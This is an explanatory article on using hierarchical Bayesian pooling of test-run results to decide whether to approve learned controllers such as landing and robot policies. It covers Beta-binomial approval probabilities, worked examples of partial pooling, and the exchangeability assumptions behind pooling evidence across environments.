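# Hierarchical Bayesian pooling of validation evidence across controllers and environments

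## Approving a controller from a limited number of test runs

Hierarchical Bayesian pooling is a statistical method that estimates an unknown quantity for one member of a group from that member's own data and, usually with less weight, data from the others. It can help people decide whether to approve a learned controller. A controller is the part of a machine that chooses its actions, such as the software that lands an aircraft, moves a robot arm or drives a car. A learned controller acquired its behaviour from data or from trial and error, and reading its code doesn't reveal how often it will fail, so whoever has to approve it tests it. Tests on real hardware are slow and expensive, and there are often too few to support a decision. Results from an earlier version of the controller, a simulator or another city might help, and a hierarchical model can estimate how much weight to give them.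 It extends a simpler model that uses only one controller's own results under one set of conditions.

### Runs and reliability

A run is one test episode that ends in success or failure, such as a landing, an attempt to put a mug on a shelf, or a drive along a route. Wind, lighting and starting position vary from run to run, and the environment is the distribution they are drawn from. The controller's reliability in that environment, written *p*, is the probability that a run succeeds. Testers observe *s* successes and *f* failures in *n* runs, but never *p* itself.

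The arithmetic below assumes that runs are independent, meaning that for a given *p*, the outcome of one run carries no information about the next. Testers have to arrange for this. For *Memory Without Curation* (2026), a paper on robot policies with a learned memory, an operator reset and randomised the scene before every real-world attempt. Factory work does not always allow a reset. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of simulated industrial tasks, a robot does many jobs within one run, and each job starts from whatever state the last one left behind. *HolidayFactory 1.0* warns that counting those jobs as independent observations underestimates the uncertainty. Fifty-eight jobs in one continuous shift may provide far less evidence than 58 separate runs.

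### From counts to an approval probability

The observed success rate *s*/*n* is the obvious estimate of *p*, but it doesn't show how many tests were run. It is 100% for both 5 successes out of 5 and 500 out of 500. Bayesian inference distinguishes the two cases by using a probability distribution to describe what the testers know about *p*.

The prior distribution describes how plausible each value of *p* is before any run. When nothing else is known, a common choice is the uniform prior, which gives every value between 0 and 1 the same weight. The likelihood is the probability of the observed results for each possible value of *p*, which is *p*ˢ(1 − *p*)ᶠ for *s* successes and *f* failures in a particular order. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the total is 1, gives the posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each value is after the runs.

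With a uniform prior, the posterior is proportional to *p*ˢ(1 − *p*)ᶠ, so it is a Beta distribution with parameters *s* + 1 and *f* + 1. The uniform prior is itself Beta(1, 1), so each success adds one to the first parameter and each failure adds one to the second. The posterior mean is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), the success rate testers would report if they had started with one success and one failure already recorded.

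A 95% credible interval is a range that contains 95% of the posterior probability. After 96 successes in 100 runs the posterior is Beta(97, 5), and the interval that leaves 2.5% on either side goes from about 90.2% to 98.4%.

An approver only needs to know whether *p* reaches some required level *p*₀. The approval probability is the posterior probability that it does. For a requirement of 95%, those 96 successes in 100 runs give an approval probability of 0.573. Although the observed rate is above the requirement, the controller is only slightly more likely than not to meet it.

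The approver approves the controller when the approval probability reaches an upper threshold, say 0.95, rejects it when the probability falls to a lower threshold, say 0.05, and orders more runs otherwise. An approval is false if the controller's true reliability is below the requirement. At the time of approval, the posterior probability of a false approval is one minus the approval probability.

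The mathematics does not require that the probability of meeting the standard be at least 0.95. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026) derives the threshold for factory processes from the losses caused by the two possible mistakes. The expected loss from accepting is the loss from a false acceptance, *c*ₐ, times the posterior probability that the process is below standard. The expected loss from rejecting is the loss from a false rejection, *c*ᵣ, times the posterior probability that the process meets the standard. Accepting is therefore better when the probability of being below standard is at most *c*ᵣ/(*c*ₐ + *c*ᵣ). A threshold of 0.95 is appropriate if approving a bad controller is 19 times as harmful as rejecting a good one. That ratio looks low for a passenger aircraft, and a ratio of 99 to 1 would raise the threshold to 0.99.

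### How many runs it takes

After *n* runs without a failure, the posterior is Beta(*n* + 1, 1), and the probability that *p* lies below *p*₀ is *p*₀ⁿ⁺¹. With a 95% requirement (*p*₀ = 0.95) and an approval threshold of 0.95, approval requires 0.95ⁿ⁺¹ to be at most 0.05. Since 0.95⁵⁸ is 0.0510 and 0.95⁵⁹ is 0.0485, the controller needs at least 58 runs without a failure. Raising the approval threshold to 0.99 raises the minimum to 89.

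If a controller fails once in *n* runs, the probability that *p* lies below 95% is 0.95ⁿ⁺¹ + (*n* + 1) × 0.05 × 0.95ⁿ, which first drops to 0.05 at *n* = 92. A controller that fails once in its first 58 runs must therefore complete 92 in all, with 91 successes. Only the totals enter the formula, so a failure on run 3 has the same effect as one on run 50.

The number of clean runs needed depends far more on the required success rate than on the threshold. If the requirement is 99.9%, the approver needs 2,994 clean runs at the same 0.95 threshold. The number is roughly three divided by the failure probability that the approver will tolerate, which gives 60 for 0.05 and 3,000 for 0.001.

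Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, applied the same uniform-prior calculation to software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. Each run was a demand, meaning a set of sensor readings that should trigger a safe shutdown, and a simulator supplied demands representative of real operation. The design requirement was a failure probability of at most one in a thousand, and they asked for 99% confidence that the software met it.

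| Failures so far | Total runs for 95% reliability, threshold 0.95 | Total runs for 99.9% reliability, threshold 0.99 (Littlewood and Wright) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 92 | 6,635 |
| 2 | 123 | 8,402 |
| 3 | 152 | 10,041 |

The figure of 59 clean runs, familiar from quality control, comes from the frequentist version of the test. Littlewood and Wright prove that this version always requires exactly one more clean run than the Bayesian version. The larger difference is in interpretation. Frequentist 99% confidence means that 99% of the upper bounds the procedure might produce would lie above the true failure probability. Bayesian 99% confidence is the probability that this particular system's failure probability lies below the bound, and it depends on the prior.

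Robot tests are usually small compared with these counts. For *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), a team at the Toyota Research Institute ran each policy 50 times per task and condition on real robots and, with a few exceptions, 200 times in simulation. These numbers are generous for comparing policies, which was the team's aim, but small for approval. Fifty successes in 50 runs would give an approval probability of 0.927 against a 95% requirement, just short of the threshold, and 200 successes in 200 runs would give 0.18 against a 99.9% requirement. Even a controller with a true reliability of 99% has only a 56% chance of completing 58 runs without a failure.

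Simulation can supply many more runs. In the lander simulation of *Praxist* (2026), a new controller landed successfully in all 12,288 test cases. If the cases were independent and nobody had used them to choose the controller, this result would satisfy even the 99.9% requirement with an approval probability above 0.9999. Few people would let the controller carry passengers on that basis, because the main difficulty is now how relevant the runs are to real flights rather than how many there are.

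### Failures, repairs and forecasts

Regulators rarely let testing continue straight after a failure. The reactor's operator would have had to find and repair the fault first, and the natural proposal was then to restart the original test from zero. Littlewood and Wright show that this can be lenient, because it discards the failure along with the earlier successes. Their alternative keeps the whole record. If the first failure comes on demand 1,000, the repaired system must complete another 5,635 demands without failing, for a total of 6,635. If the first failure comes on demand 4,602, another 2,033 are enough. For the 95% requirement, the same method calls for 82 more runs without failure after a failure on run 10, and 34 more after a failure on run 58.

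Counting the old version's runs in full towards the new one is already an extreme way of sharing evidence between two versions of a system. It assumes that the repair did no harm, and Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that their rules ignore the possibility of a repair introducing a new and worse fault.

They also point out that a controller can pass such a test and still be unsafe to use. An approval probability of 0.99 leaves a 1% chance that the failure probability is between one in a thousand and one, and the bound doesn't show where in that range it falls. A forecast of future runs is more useful in practice. Under a uniform prior, a controller with *n* clean runs gets through the next *m* without failure with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). After 58 clean runs, the chance that the next 58 are also clean is 59/117, or about 50%. That should worry an operator who plans thousands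 of landings a year, even though the controller has just passed.

### Twelve simulated landing controllers

An experiment from May 2026 applied the approve, reject or continue rule to simulated landings. The experimenters trained landing policies by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. They used two standard algorithms, PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and SAC (soft actor-critic). They saved a copy of the PPO policy after every million training steps, up to 10 million, and a copy of the SAC policy after 1 million and 2 million steps. Each copy counted as a separate controller, and only runs made after it was saved counted as evidence.

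The landings used a simplified two-dimensional world with random variation in starting altitude, speed, pitch angle, actuators, sensor noise and outside disturbances. A run succeeded only if the vehicle touched down within set tolerances for position, vertical and horizontal speed and pitch, and with enough ground contact. The required reliability was 95%, the prior was uniform, and the thresholds were 0.95 for approval and 0.05 for rejection. Each controller had at most 100 runs, with an update after each and no decision before run 30.

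Without that minimum, an approver following the rule would reject controllers on almost no evidence. Under a uniform prior, the approval probability before the first run is exactly 0.05, which is already the rejection threshold, and a failure on the first run lowers it to 0.0025. By run 30, it takes four failures to reject a controller, and with three the decision is still open.

Nine of the twelve controllers were rejected by run 32. PPO-10M, the copy saved after 10 million steps, had a reported success rate of 95.7%, so simply comparing that rate with the requirement would have led to approval. Its approval probability was 0.573, however, and after 100 runs the verdict was still to continue testing. PPO-7M also ended undecided, with a success rate of 94.1% and an approval probability of 0.24. SAC-2M was the only controller approved, with a success rate of 99% and an approval probability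 of 0.9645. More training did not reliably help. PPO-8M, trained for one million more steps than PPO-7M, had a success rate of 87.2% and an approval probability of 0.0005.

The reported approval probabilities match what the Beta formula gives for 96 successes in 100 runs for PPO-10M and 99 in 100 for SAC-2M. The success column presumably uses some other count, since 100 runs cannot give a rate of 95.7%. The results also report that SAC-2M was approved at run 74, which cannot happen under the stated rule. A controller with no failures passes at run 58. One with a single failure in those first 58 runs has an approval probability of only 0.89 at run 74 and passes at run 92. With two failures it would need 123 runs, which is over the limit. Approving SAC-2M is still justified, since 99 successes in 100 runs clear the threshold, but the reported approval at run 74 is not evidence that the sequential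 procedure saved any particular number of runs.

The experimenters state two limits that matter more than this slip. One is that their results hold only for the distribution of conditions they simulated. *Praxist* shows how much this can matter. Its baseline, an older controller, landed in 5.7% of the ordinary cases, 6.4% of those somewhat outside the ordinary range and none of the hardest ones. A change of conditions can also have the opposite effect from the one expected. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, one policy for turning a cup upside down succeeded in a third of its simulated runs under normal conditions, and in 89 of the 200 runs the robot never left its starting pose. The robot did not freeze in this way when the team deliberately shifted the conditions.

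The other limit is that the experimenters did not test whether the approval probabilities are calibrated. If they are, then among many controllers that each receive 0.95, about 95 in 100 truly meet the requirement. The experimenters did not repeat the procedure on controllers of known reliability, so the rate of false approvals is unknown. That rate depends heavily on which controllers come up for approval. Using a uniform prior amounts to assuming that one in twenty untested candidates meets a 95% requirement. If a developer's candidates are generally worse than this assumption implies, 58 clean runs leave more doubt than the formula shows.

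### Where a better prior could come from

The prior can also include other evidence. A Beta(31, 1) prior is equivalent to a uniform prior updated on 30 clean runs, so meeting the 95% requirement takes 28 further clean runs instead of 58. This reduction is justified only if the other evidence warrants crediting the controller with those 30 runs.

The landing experimenters left a hierarchical version of their rule to future work. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) contains a hierarchical model for software agents built on language models. An agent's reliability in each subdomain comes from a common Beta distribution, whose unknown centre and concentration are estimated using data from all subdomains, so the estimate for a subdomain with few tests also draws on results from the others. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) uses "hierarchical" differently, for a release check on question-answering software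 that computes a separate Beta posterior for each class of test item and then takes a weighted average, without sharing evidence between classes. *Memory Without Curation* pools the data completely for its summary plots, adding up the successes from all tasks as though they came from a single task.

Simply adding another controller's runs is risky when the result decides an approval, because the verdict can depend on which related controller's runs the approver adds. In the landing data, adding SAC-2M's 100 runs to PPO-10M's raises PPO-10M's approval probability from 0.573 to 0.94, while adding PPO-8M's runs instead lowers it to 0.013.

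## How a hierarchical model shares evidence

An approver with results from several related controllers can analyze those results in three ways. With no pooling, the approver estimates each controller's reliability from its own runs alone. With complete pooling, the approver combines all the runs as though every controller had the same reliability, which is how SAC-2M's runs were added to PPO-10M's. With partial pooling, the approver allows the reliabilities to differ, estimates how much they differ, and moves each controller's estimate part of the way toward the others. The estimates move less when the controllers appear to differ more.

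Wilson and Fronczyk (2016), in *Bayesian Reliability*, illustrate partial pooling with a torpedo that two kinds of helicopter and three kinds of aeroplane can drop. The launcher sits in a different place on each aircraft, so they expect accuracy to be similar but not identical. Their model gives each of the five launchers its own average miss distance and treats the five averages as draws from one common distribution. Tests of one launcher help estimate that distribution, which improves the estimates for the other four. For learned controllers, the groups that correspond to launchers can be controllers, environments, or controller-environment pairs.

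### The weight on a group's own results

The arithmetic is simplest when everything follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Suppose that testers have one measurement *y*ⱼ of an unknown quantity θⱼ for each group *j*. The measurement error has variance σ², and the true values vary around an overall mean μ with variance τ². Reading "~" as "has the distribution", the model is:

*y*ⱼ ~ Normal(θⱼ, σ²)

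θⱼ ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

For known μ, σ and τ, multiplying the two densities gives a posterior for θⱼ proportional to

exp[−(*y*ⱼ − θⱼ)²/2σ² − (θⱼ − μ)²/2τ²].

The exponent is quadratic in θⱼ, so the posterior is also normal. It peaks where the derivative of the exponent is zero, at (*y*ⱼ − θⱼ)/σ² = (θⱼ − μ)/τ². Solving for θⱼ gives the estimate

λ*y*ⱼ + (1 − λ)μ, where λ = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

The weight λ is the share of a group's estimate that comes from its own data. The rest comes from μ, and statisticians call the resulting movement toward μ shrinkage. As τ goes to zero, λ also goes to zero and all groups get the same estimate, which is complete pooling. As τ grows, λ approaches 1 and each group's estimate approaches its own measurement. Running a group more times also raises its λ, because σ² is roughly inversely proportional to the number of runs. When all groups have the same number of runs,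 the group furthest from μ moves the most.

If μ were known, the posterior variance would be λσ², which is always smaller than the σ² of the group's own measurement. *Multi-Task Off-Policy Learning from Bandit Feedback* (Hong, Kveton and colleagues, 2023) uses the same algebra to learn separate decision rules for many similar tasks, such as recommending items to different users. In its formula, not knowing μ adds (1 − λ)² times the variance of μ. Each group counts as a single observation of μ with variance τ² + σ², so four equally tested groups leave μ with a variance of (τ² + σ²)/4 when little else is known about it. Testing the same four groups for longer reduces σ² but can never bring the variance of μ below τ²/4, so testers need more groups to learn more about the population.

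Lindley and Smith presented the formula for λ in *Bayes Estimates for the Linear Model* (1972) as the simplest case of a general theory covering regressions and designed experiments. They derived the formula from exchangeability, the judgement that, before anyone sees results, the groups' labels give no reason to expect one group to do better than another. They also insisted that users check whether this judgement is realistic before relying on the estimates.

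### Better on average

Shrinkage can also be justified without a prior. In 1961 James and Stein found an estimator of several means at once whose expected total squared error is lower than that of the separate sample means, whatever the true means are. In *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations* (1975), Efron and Morris interpreted the estimator as empirical Bayes, meaning that the prior is estimated from the data, and used it to predict baseball averages. They explained the result to general readers in *Stein's Paradox in Statistics* (Scientific American, 1977).

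The baseball data cover 18 players, giving each player's results from 45 attempts to hit early in the 1970 season and his record for the rest of the year. A tutorial for Stan, a program for fitting Bayesian models, reanalyses them with no, complete and partial pooling. Using each player's early average to forecast his average for the rest of the year gives a total squared error of about 0.086. Partial pooling on the log-odds scale gives about 0.026, and complete pooling does almost as well at 0.028 because the players differed so little.

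Roberto Clemente, the one exceptional player, had the best early average, 0.400, and batted 0.346 for the rest of the season. The log-odds model estimated 0.29 for him, slightly further from the truth than his early average, even though the total error across players fell by about two-thirds. A second partial-pooling model, which used a Beta distribution for the population, came closer with an estimate of 0.32.

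Lindley and Smith report a larger test, which predicted students' grades at 22 American colleges from four entrance tests. With a quarter of the 1968 data, separate regressions for each college had a mean squared error of 0.6208 on the 1969 students. Hierarchical estimates from the same quarter had an error of 0.5603, nearly matching the 0.5596 that separate regressions achieved with all the data. A similar saving would be valuable to someone paying for robot tests, but with all the data the hierarchical estimates reduced the error by less than 2%. These errors are also averages across colleges, whereas an approver has to decide about one controller, which may be the best or worst of its family.

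### Example A: when pooling lowers the approval probability

In *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, Jiang and Yang (2026) ran the landing experiment in which PPO-10M ended with an approval probability of 0.573. Its results are natural to pool with those of four earlier copies of the same policy, PPO-6M to PPO-9M. The counts used here, reconstructed from the published approval probabilities, are 89, 94, 87, 89 and 96 successes in 100 runs each for PPO-6M to PPO-10M.

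For success counts it is convenient to use a Beta distribution as the common population. Writing its mean as *m* and its weight as κ, the distribution is Beta(*m*κ, (1 − *m*)κ). A controller with *s* successes in *n* runs then has the posterior Beta(*m*κ + *s*, (1 − *m*)κ + *n* − *s*). The population therefore counts like κ extra runs with a success rate of *m*. (Stan's tutorial counts κ − 2, because it measures from the uniform prior, whose two parameters already add up to 2.)

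The quickest way to choose *m* and κ is to match the mean and variance of the five results:

1. The average success rate is 0.91, so *m* = 0.91.
2. The variance of the five observed rates is 0.00145.
3. Chance alone would produce a variance of about 0.00081 with 100 runs per controller.
4. That leaves about 0.00064 for real differences, which is a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points.
5. A Beta distribution has variance *m*(1 − *m*)/(κ + 1), and setting this equal to 0.00064 gives κ of about 127.

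The fitted population is roughly Beta(116, 11.5). Adding PPO-10M's 96 successes and 4 failures gives Beta(212, 15.5), with a mean of 93.2% and an approval probability of 0.13. PPO-8M's estimate rises from the observed 87% to 89.2%. Each controller's own runs have a weight of 100/(100 + κ), or 44%. The normal formula gives the same weight, 0.00064/(0.00064 + 0.00081).

Pooling has made approval less likely here because PPO-10M has the best score of five similar controllers, and the best of several noisy scores is more likely than the others to be partly due to luck. Similar controllers average about 90%, so PPO-10M's 96 successes look more like a good run by a controller whose true reliability is below 95%.

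The exact figure of 0.13 is not very reliable, because five controllers provide very little information about κ. Even with 18 baseball players, Stan's 80% interval for κ ran from about 25 to more than 200. The landing result is also sensitive to how κ is estimated. Omitting step 3 counts sampling noise as real variation, which lowers κ to about 55 and raises the approval probability to 0.37.

Estimating the population from only the other four controllers has a stronger effect. Their observed rates vary slightly less than expected by chance, so the estimated spread is zero and κ is infinite. The estimated population is then a single point at 89.75%, so PPO-10M could not be approved even after a thousand clean runs. A full Bayesian analysis avoids this by averaging over plausible values of κ instead of fixing one, although with so few groups the prior for the spread then affects the result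 considerably.

Adding a much worse controller can raise the approval probability of a good one. PPO-1M, the earliest copy, had a reported success rate of 41.3%. If it joins the other five, the fitted population becomes so wide that κ drops to about 2.5, and the approval probability of PPO-10M rises to 0.68, which is higher than with no pooling. The population mean is now only 83%, but with such a low κ the Beta distribution puts about 40% of its probability above 95%, where a uniform prior puts 5%. PPO-10M's own 96 successes rule out the low end, so most of the remaining probability is near the top. The early copy's crashes are no reason to think better of PPO-10M. The increase comes from fitting one smooth distribution to a family that contains an obvious outlier.

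Lindley and Smith note that groups with a known order require a different prior. The five copies can be ordered by length of training, although their results hardly follow that order.

### The full model with controllers and environments

Approval usually concerns a particular controller in a particular environment, while the available results come from several of each. The model then needs an effect for the controller, an effect for the environment, and an effect for the combination. For controller *i* in environment *j*, with *s*ᵢⱼ successes in *n*ᵢⱼ runs, it is:

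*s*ᵢⱼ ~ Binomial(*n*ᵢⱼ, *p*ᵢⱼ)

log[*p*ᵢⱼ/(1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)] = μ + *a*ᵢ + *e*ⱼ + *x*ᵢⱼ

*a*ᵢ ~ Normal(0, τₐ²)

*e*ⱼ ~ Normal(0, τₑ²)

*x*ᵢⱼ ~ Normal(0, τₓ²)

τₐ, τₑ, τₓ ~ half-Normal(0, 1)

The binomial distribution in the first line gives the probability of each possible number of successes when runs are independent. The second line expresses reliability as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of success probability to failure probability. A reliability of 95% means odds of 19 to 1 and log-odds of 2.94. The log-odds rise to 4.60 at 99% and 6.91 at 99.9%. Log-odds can take any value, so adding effects never produces a reliability above 100%. They also suit high reliabilities, where the difference between 99% and 99.9% matters far more than that between 50% and 51%.

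Here μ is the overall mean, *a*ᵢ is the effect of controller *i*, *e*ⱼ is the effect of environment *j*, and *x*ᵢⱼ is the interaction specific to that pair. Each kind of effect has its own spread, τ. If controllers are nearly interchangeable but cities differ greatly, τₐ will be small and τₑ large, and the model will share evidence strongly between controllers but only weakly between cities.

The last line gives the three spreads a half-normal prior, which is the positive half of a bell curve. Stan's tutorial uses the same prior for the baseball players. With a spread of 1 around a typical reliability of 99%, about two-thirds of groups would lie between 97.3% and 99.6%.

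The overall mean, μ, also needs a prior. A simple choice is to make the reliability that corresponds to μ uniform between 0 and 1. The baseball prior for μ would be a poor choice here because it is centred on log-odds of −1, a success rate of 27%. That is sensible for hitting a baseball, but it puts a 95% reliable controller almost four standard deviations from the centre. The tutorial also says to change this prior for other applications.

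### Why the interaction matters

Suppose two landing controllers each make 100 runs in calm air and 100 in gusts. The first succeeds in all 100 calm runs and 94 gusty ones, while the second succeeds in 94 calm runs and all 100 gusty ones. Each controller has 194 successes in total, and so does each environment. A model without *x*ᵢⱼ therefore estimates no difference between the controllers or between the environments, and gives all four pairings a success rate of 97%. The first controller would then appear to meet a 95% requirement in gusts, although it succeeded in only 94% of its gusty runs.

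The reason is that controller and environment effects add up when the model has no interaction term. A change of environment then shifts every controller's log-odds by the same amount, so the model cannot represent gusts as a particular weakness of one controller. Learned controllers can easily have such weaknesses. A policy may have been trained with few gusts, or may rely on a camera that works badly in low sun. With the interaction, the 94 successes in gusts can lower the first controller's estimate in gusts without lowering its estimate in calm air by the same amount.

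For a pairing that nobody has tested, the best guess is still μ + *a*ᵢ + *e*ⱼ, but the interaction adds τₓ² to its variance on the log-odds scale. Leaving the interaction out removes that uncertainty by assumption for the pairings on which an approver has the least evidence.

Lindley and Smith's two-factor model has separate variances for the effects of experimental treatments and blocks, but no interaction between them. In their main example, each treatment appears once in each block, so an effect specific to one combination could not be distinguished from measurement error. Running each controller repeatedly in each environment avoids this problem, because the binomial distribution determines how much the success count should vary by chance, and any further variation between pairings can be treated as interaction.

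The test plan still has to cross controllers with environments. If every controller ran in a different city, nobody could tell whether a poor result came from the controller, the city or the combination. The prior would then determine how much of the result the model attributes to each.

### How software computes the posterior

The posterior has no simple formula when μ and the spreads are unknown. Lindley and Smith instead estimated the effects for assumed variances, re-estimated the variances from those effects, and repeated until the values settled. This gives point estimates but no measure of their precision, so it cannot be used to calculate an approval probability.

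Modern software uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that moves through the possible values of all the unknowns and visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Each step produces a draw, which contains one value for μ, each spread and each effect. For each draw, the software calculates the controller's reliability in the chosen environment. The estimated approval probability is the share of draws in which that reliability is at least *p*₀. If 9,640 of 10,000 draws meet the requirement, the approval probability is about 0.964.

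Small values of the spread, τ, are hard to sample. When τ is close to zero, all the effects must be too, so the region to explore narrows like a funnel. A sampler whose steps suit the wide part of the funnel can fail to enter the neck. In Stan's baseball example, the obvious way of writing the log-odds model produced 87 warnings of this problem, and 10,000 draws of τ contained only as much information as 236 independent draws. Writing each effect as τ times a standard normal variable, and taking smaller steps, raised that number from 236 to 3,634.

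This matters to approvers because the missing draws come from the region where the groups are most alike, so a sampler that misses that region understates how much pooling the data support. In Example A, that would make PPO-10M look better than it should.

### Example B: when pooling raises the approval probability

Suppose a new variant has succeeded in all 30 of its runs, and its four siblings have each succeeded in 99 of 100 runs in the same environment. With a uniform prior and no pooling, the new variant's approval probability for a 95% requirement is 0.80, below the 0.95 threshold.

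Complete pooling approves the variant before its first run because it assumes the variant is as reliable as its siblings, whose 396 successes in 400 runs give an approval probability of 0.99999. The variant could then crash in 9 of its 30 landings and still pass, because the combined record would be 417 successes in 430 runs and the approval probability would be 0.97.

Because there is only one environment, the partial-pooling model includes only the controller effect. The table shows the approval probability for three fixed values of τ, the spread between controllers on the log-odds scale. The prior is uniform on the reliability that corresponds to μ, and the figures come from numerical integration.

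| Treatment of the siblings' runs | Approval probability before the variant's first run | After 30 successes in 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Complete pooling (τ = 0) | 0.99999 | above 0.99999 |
| Partial pooling, τ = 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.997 |
| Partial pooling, τ = 1 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Partial pooling, τ = 2 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| No pooling, uniform prior | 0.05 | 0.80 |

With τ = 0.5, the variant still passes without a single test, which is a good reason to require a minimum number of its own runs regardless of the pooled figure. With τ = 1, it passes after about a dozen clean runs of its own, compared with 58 under no pooling.

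The last column does not fall toward 0.80 as τ grows, even though a large spread might seem to mean no pooling. A wide bell curve on the log-odds scale is very different from a uniform prior on reliability because it puts much of its probability close to 0% and close to 100%. Thirty clean runs rule out the low end and barely change the high end, so the variant passes at all three values of τ. The same thing happened in Example A when PPO-1M joined the family. Part of the gain over no pooling therefore comes from the siblings' results and part from the shape of the population distribution, which the approver chose.

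The siblings' results favour the upper rows of the table. Their four identical scores vary less than chance would normally produce, so a moment estimate of τ would again be zero. But those scores describe only the siblings and don't show whether the change that created the new variant also introduced a fault. A dozen clean runs are a weak check for one, because a variant with a true reliability of 94%, just below the requirement, would pass all twelve nearly half the time.

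## When environments differ systematically

Every pooled estimate so far has relied on the judgement that the groups are exchangeable. This judgement often fails for test environments, because testers usually know a good deal about a simulator or an icy road before the first run. In many cases the problem is visible in the results, but not when every test environment differs from deployment in the same direction. A hierarchical model can then give a high probability that an unsafe controller is safe.

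### What exchangeability means

The unknown reliabilities θ₁, …, θ_J of J groups are exchangeable if their joint probability distribution stays the same under any reordering of the labels. For example, a tester who treats two cities as exchangeable must give the same probability to "city A at 99% and city B at 93%" as to "city A at 93% and city B at 99%". The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) gives a practical test, which is that seeing the values without the labels should not help anyone guess the labels.

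Groups can be exchangeable however much their reliabilities differ, provided that nobody knows in advance which are higher. A tester who expects a disaster in one of five cities, but has no idea which, can treat all five as exchangeable. By contrast, three controllers with reliabilities of 98.1%, 98.2% and 98.3% are not exchangeable to a tester who knows that each one improved on the last, even though they are very similar.

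Exchangeability also differs from independence. If the reliabilities were independent, results from one group would carry no information about another, and pooling would not help. When they are exchangeable, a good result in one city usually raises the reliability we expect in the others.

De Finetti's theorem connects this judgement to the hierarchical model. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved it for yes-or-no events around 1930, and others later extended it to quantities of any kind. If the groups are exchangeable and the sequence of groups could continue indefinitely, their joint distribution has the form

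P(θ₁, …, θ_J) = ∫ g(θ₁ | φ) × … × g(θ_J | φ) π(φ) dφ.

The reliabilities behave like independent draws from one common distribution *g*, whose parameters φ are unknown and have a prior π. In the earlier normal model, φ consists of μ and τ. A tester who accepts exchangeability can therefore use a common distribution without claiming that anyone picked the cities at random. The theorem does not determine the shape of *g*, so using a normal distribution is a further assumption.

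The condition about continuing indefinitely also matters. Suppose a tester knows that exactly three of ten controllers are faulty, but not which three. The ten are exchangeable, but finding a faulty one makes each of the others less likely to be faulty. No common-distribution model can reproduce this dependence.

An approval requires the tested groups to be exchangeable with one another and with the environment where the controller will work. Most of the difficulty comes from the second requirement.

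### Four hard cases

Successive checkpoints of one training run have a natural order. Suppose four checkpoints have reliabilities of 99%, 98%, 96% and 93%, because training has started to do harm. A model that ignores the order predicts about 97% for the fifth checkpoint, the average on the log-odds scale. A straight line fitted to the same four points on that scale predicts about 87%. If the checkpoints were improving, ignoring the order would make the newest one look too weak.

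Exchangeability depends on what people know. If an approver has results from five dry cities and one icy one, the label "icy" is a reason to expect worse results, so the six are not exchangeable. They would be exchangeable to someone who knew that one of the six was icy but not which. Weather forecasters have a similar problem with ensembles, which are sets of forecasts they run side by side. *Post-processing multi-ensemble temperature and precipitation forecasts through an Exchangeable Gamma Normal model* (2018) gives the example of a Canadian ensemble whose even- and odd-numbered members come from different meteorological models. The paper divides such an ensemble into subsets whose members are exchangeable.

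A real test track is an even harder case. Ten simulators may well be exchangeable with one another, but few engineers would consider the track exchangeable with them. If engineers saw eleven unlabelled results, ten close together and one some way off, most would correctly guess that the outlier came from the track.

Variants that developers kept because they tested well are misleading in a less obvious way. Suppose a developer tests 20 variants 100 times each, and all have a true reliability of exactly 95%. The best four will average about 97.7% by luck alone. Their scores will also tend to be closer together than chance would normally make them, so a model fitted to only these four will probably estimate a spread near zero and pull a new variant strongly towards 97.7%. Including the 16 discarded variants corrects this, because the whole family averages about 95%. The FDA asks drug companies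 to fix their criteria for including earlier studies in advance, partly to stop them choosing only the favourable ones.

### Modelling the known causes

When testers know why some groups should do better than others, they can often include the reason in the model and pool only the remaining differences. The FDA gives the example of a cancer drug that acts on a particular molecular target. Doctors expect the drug to work better in patients whose cancer has the target than in patients whose cancer does not. The effects in the two subgroups are therefore not exchangeable, because one ordering is more likely than the other. The FDA suggests including every known cause of such differences in the model, after which it may be reasonable to treat the remaining differences between subgroups as exchangeable. Statisticians call this conditional exchangeability.

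For the icy city, the log-odds of success in city *j* become

μ + β × iceⱼ + eⱼ, with eⱼ ~ Normal(0, τ²).

Here iceⱼ is 1 for an icy city and 0 for a dry one, and β is the effect of ice. Only the remainders eⱼ share a common distribution, so good results in dry cities no longer directly raise the estimate for an icy city. For checkpoints, training length can be included in the same way.

With only one icy city, testers cannot separate the effect of a covariate such as ice from everything else that is unusual about that city. If the prior on β is weak, a prediction for a second icy city has a variance of at least 2τ² on the log-odds scale, one τ² for each city's own remainder. Testers should also choose the covariates before they see the results, because the worst city in any set will have some unusual feature, and adding that feature to the model afterwards can explain away almost any failures.

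This approach works for causes that vary among the tested groups. If all the tests differ from deployment in the same way, the test results cannot show how large the effect of that difference is.

### A shift that all the tests share

Suppose testers run a controller in several simulators. Let θ be its log-odds of success in the real environment. Its log-odds in simulator *j* are

θ + δ + dⱼ,

where dⱼ is particular to that simulator and δ is an error common to all of them, perhaps because none models worn tyres. The argument against simply pooling the simulators has four premises:

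1. The model learns τ from differences between the tested groups.
2. The shared shift δ cancels in those differences, since (θ + δ + dⱼ) − (θ + δ + dₖ) = dⱼ − dₖ. The estimated τ is therefore the same whether δ is zero or enormous.
3. The average across simulators estimates θ + δ, and it becomes more precise as testers add simulators and runs.
4. The model treats the real environment as one more draw from the population of simulators, so it expects the real log-odds to lie within a few τ of θ + δ.

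Therefore, when δ is large compared with τ, more testing narrows the interval around the wrong value. The first three premises are algebra, so an approver who wants to avoid this conclusion has to reject the fourth and make a claim about δ.

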